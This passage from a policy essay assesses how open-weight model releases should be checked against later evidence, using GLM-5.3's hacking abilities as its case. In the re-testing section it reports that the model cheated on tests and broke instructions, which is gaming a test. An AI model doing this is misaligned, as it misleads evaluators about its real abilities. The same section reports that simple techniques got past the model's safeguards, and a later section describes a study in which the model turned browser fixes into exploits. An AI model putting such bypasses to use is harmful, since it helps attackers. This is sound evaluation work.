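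A lack of agreed methods may have discouraged developers more than the cost of testing. At least two toolkits for testing modified models exist, one of them by Dombrowski and colleagues, but the result of an attack depends on the training data, the number of training steps and many other settings. A safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another, and no developer can try every combination. There is also no standard way to measure an attacker's effort, so two developers' results may not be comparable. If a developer reports that an attack failed, critics can therefore object that it didn't try hard enough, an objection it can avoid by reporting nothing.

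The law gives developers little reason to publish their risk assessments. The US government's review scheme is voluntary, so extending it to open-weight models wouldn't oblige anyone to take part. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, but they can comply without publishing enough for the public to check their conclusions.

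Legal duty can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI published its gpt-oss study without being legally required to. It was already testing its closed models against its own framework and had the staff and tests ready. A company that mainly publishes weights may not have either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, partly because a determined user can eventually undo any safeguard.

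Some assessments probably exist but remain private. Stan reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. Outside testing is encouraging, but a rater needs the results to judge how much risk the release added. There may also be careful unpublished work behind some of the survey's "no mention" entries, and a rater would need those results too.

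Developers could also make it easier for others to do the work. According to the survey, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

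## Checking assessments against evidence after release

A developer can earn a high grade for an assessment and still be wrong about the risk. Its testers might compare the right models, report honest intervals and miss a technique that someone discovers a month later. An assurance with no evidence behind it can also turn out to be true. The grade measures how well a developer supported its claim with what it could know at the time. Whether the claim was correct depends on evidence that mostly arrives after the release:

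- *Independent re-testing.* Outsiders run the model and its open-weight rivals on the same tests, or on harder ones.
- *Improved elicitation.* Someone finds prompts, tools or training that bring out abilities the developer missed.
- *Recorded misuse.* Investigators find that attackers used the model.
- *Attackers' choice of models.* Criminals who switch to a new model presumably get something from it that they couldn't get from the old one.

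GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, is a useful case because several outside groups tested its hacking abilities within about ten weeks.

### What Z.AI published with GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced the model on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.AI said it uses systems to screen risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only Z.AI's own service. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought Z.AI was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety to justify delaying a release of weights.

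The model card, *GLM-5.3*, has no section on risk, but Z.AI writes in it that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during later training. The pace may have surprised the company, but it must have expected some improvement, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise.

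The card does contain scores on dangerous skills, which is more than Z.AI offered in June. CAISI noted that the company had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: turning a flaw into an attack | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released a day before the announcement, scored 83.3% on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 improved on what people could already download by about a point. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 led every other open-weight model on the card by at least 14 points. A rater could give this comparison a 2, because Z.AI named strong open models and published their scores. But Z.AI drew no conclusion about risk from the scores, so later evidence can only confirm or refute the scores themselves.

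The card also contains evidence about an earlier release, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and Z.AI attributes every gain to further training. On ExploitGym's 869 attack-building tasks, that training raised the number solved within six hours from 39 to 130. Anyone who treated GLM-5.2's June scores as the limit of what its weights could do would have been wrong by August. Few attackers could match Z.AI's training, but a well-funded group would need only part of it to exceed those scores.

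### Re-tests by governments and a competitor

The outside results mostly agree with Z.AI's scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 also ranks highest among open-weight models on an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

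Re-testing can also show that a score is too high. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could succeed at multi-stage attacks but broke instructions in other tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that finds an answer by cheating hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Z.AI had tried to prevent cheating in its own tests by blocking most websites and removing records of past code changes.

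Anthropic published the most alarming assessment on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because it could build complete attacks by itself. A later summary, *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

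Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that the "lax safeguards" significantly increase what malicious actors can do. This conclusion follows for people who use the model through an online service. Stronger refusals would only have delayed people who download the model, because they can train the refusals away. For them, the larger change is that the model is better at building attacks than Kimi K3.

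Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with developers who give theirs away, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them. Anthropic's interest is a reason to seek confirmation from people who don't share it. Its claims about capability have plenty of outside support, including from CAISI, a government body that had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison of safeguards needs more outside checking because Anthropic chose the attacks and one of the products tested was its own.

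### Turning security fixes into attacks

Epoch AI's October study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), used a task closer to a real crime than a benchmark is. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before users receive them. An attacker who works out what a fix repairs can use the flaw against everyone still waiting for the update. The study tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone.

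The testers simulated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model worked without help after an opening instruction to look for unreleased fixes. To succeed, it had to build a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer.

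GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped Ament and colleagues. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. That is at least $16,700 per version, which may be nearer to what a beginner would pay for a first success.

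The method will also be less reliable in future than six successes out of six suggest. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about another $100,000 and failed.

For an absolute-risk assessment, this is strong evidence that a downloadable model can do work that used to require an expert or special access to a leading closed model. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk. Measuring what GLM-5.3 added would require giving Kimi K3 the same versions, tools and budget. It is also hard to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models using published figures. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, but this figure counts successes per fix, while Epoch AI's attacker needed only one usable fix per version.

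Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that such abilities translate directly into harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that a hacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so the attack on Firefox is one of several steps. Earlier in October, he had argued that the people warning about open models were making a falsifiable prediction of serious new harm, and that there was little public sign of that harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

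A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely kept the original view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" had been too vague a description of what the world would be like.

### What attackers use

The first evidence about attackers' preferences concerned GLM-5.2. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Such discussions show interest in the model, but they don't show that attacks using it succeeded.

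Better evidence would come from investigators who could tell which models attackers had used. For example, a security agency might report that attacks using AI agents had doubled in the three months after a release, and that half the attackers had used the new open-weight model and half had used illicitly resold access to closed models.

Such a report would show that some criminals choose an open model when they have alternatives. If the attacks were familiar but cheaper to carry out, the report would also point to a kind of risk that benchmark scores can miss.

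The report couldn't show how much the open weights added, because some people who used them would otherwise have paid for resold access. The timing also couldn't distinguish the effect of the release from the effects of better attack tools, new closed models or attackers' growing experience.

### Why harm is hard to trace to a release

Suppose investigators find 400 break-ins in which attackers used one particular open-weight model. If that model had not been released, most of those attackers would have used an older open model or resold access to a closed one, and 360 of the break-ins would still have happened. The release therefore added 40 of the 400 recorded break-ins. Nobody can observe how many would have happened without the release, so any estimate of the number it added depends on assumptions about what the attackers would have done.

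The records are also incomplete. Misuse statistics will tend to overrepresent closed models because closed providers have logs to search and open-weight developers don't. Blanco, following Lambert, reports that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. If investigators can publicly trace 1 attack in 50 to the model behind it, and a model has contributed to 50 attacks, there is still a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none would be publicly traced to it.

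Download counts don't help much in checking an assessment. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month. That figure doesn't show who downloaded the model or why, and it excludes copies shared elsewhere. The page also listed 37 lower-precision versions and three fine-tuned ones. Someone might use a renamed, modified copy of one of those in an attack next year, and investigators might never connect the attack with the August release.

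The comparison will also have changed by then. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and Ament and colleagues thought, based on early figures, that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If so, GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model for it for only about ten weeks. Harm after that date would then be harder to blame on GLM-5.3, even when an attacker used it, because a better model was available.

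### Counting the benefit to defenders

Defenders can use the same weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, which Z.AI launched with GLM-5.3. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can benefit defenders, and Lambert argues that open models help balance offence and defence.

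The benefit, like the risk, should be measured by subtracting what people could already do without the released model. Many defenders could have found those flaws with a closed model or an older open one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work, so the gain is largest for people who can't get into those programmes. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have no other way to use a model this good.

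Judging by Z.AI's own scores, the release seems to have helped more with building attacks than with finding flaws. Defenders build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, but they mostly need to find and fix flaws. A fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it gives attackers the clue that Epoch AI used in its test. Defenders who repair more flaws with AI also publish more of these clues. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how fast updates reach users. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall, and nobody has the data to support one yet.

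### What to record on release day

Outsiders can check a claim later only if the developer was specific at the start. For its three hacking tests, Z.AI's card gives the number of tasks, the time or number of steps the model was allowed, and the version of the software it ran in. A full record would also include a prediction. The examples below are invented.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact model | A digital fingerprint of the published files |
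| The tests | Names and versions of the reference models, the tools and budget each one had, and saved transcripts |
| Effort spent on elicitation | "Three engineers spent four weeks and $200,000 on fine-tuning for hacking." |
| A dated prediction | "Until March 1, no outside team that gives both models the same tools and $10,000 of training will find that ours leads model A by more than 5 points." |
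| The assumption most likely to fail | "Attackers can run model A at about the same cost." |
| Expected benefits | "Maintainers will fix at least 500 flaws found with this model by March 1." |
| A date for review | "We will publish what we got wrong after three months and again after a year." |

The prediction should be about something outsiders can measure. A prediction that "there will be no serious harm" fails because of the attribution problem, and because people will disagree afterwards about what counted as serious, as they did about Lambert's "fine".

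Developers should keep the transcripts of their original tests even if they can't publish them. When a later test gives a higher score, the transcripts can show whether the model originally lacked the skill, refused to use it or ran out of time.

### Whether to revise a grade

A rater should grade each assessment's argument and separately keep a dated note on whether its conclusions have held up. If the rater changed the grade to match new evidence, a careful developer who was unlucky would look the same as a careless one, and a lucky guess would look like good work.

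Suppose a developer reports that its model leads the best open model by 2 points and earns 12 out of 15 for the comparison. Two months later, an outside team fine-tunes both models for $5,000 and finds that the developer's model leads by 15 points. The note changes immediately to "contradicted", but whether the grade should change depends on the team's method. If the team invented the method after the release, the grade stands because the developer couldn't have tried it. If the method was standard and the developer skipped it, the rater gave too much credit and should lower the comparison score and explain why.

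The grade should also fall if the developer had a worse result and left it out. It shouldn't rise if someone else later fills a gap in the assessment. For example, Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro came long after the weights were released, so they belong in the note on that release.

The note on GLM-5.3 would record that outside tests support Z.AI's account of a large gain in the model's ability to build attacks, and that Z.AI made no claim about marginal risk to check. It should also include Epoch AI's finding that the model can turn Firefox's fixes into attacks for about $1,000. A company that wants to call its new model no more dangerous than GLM-5.3 now has to compare it with a model that has this ability.
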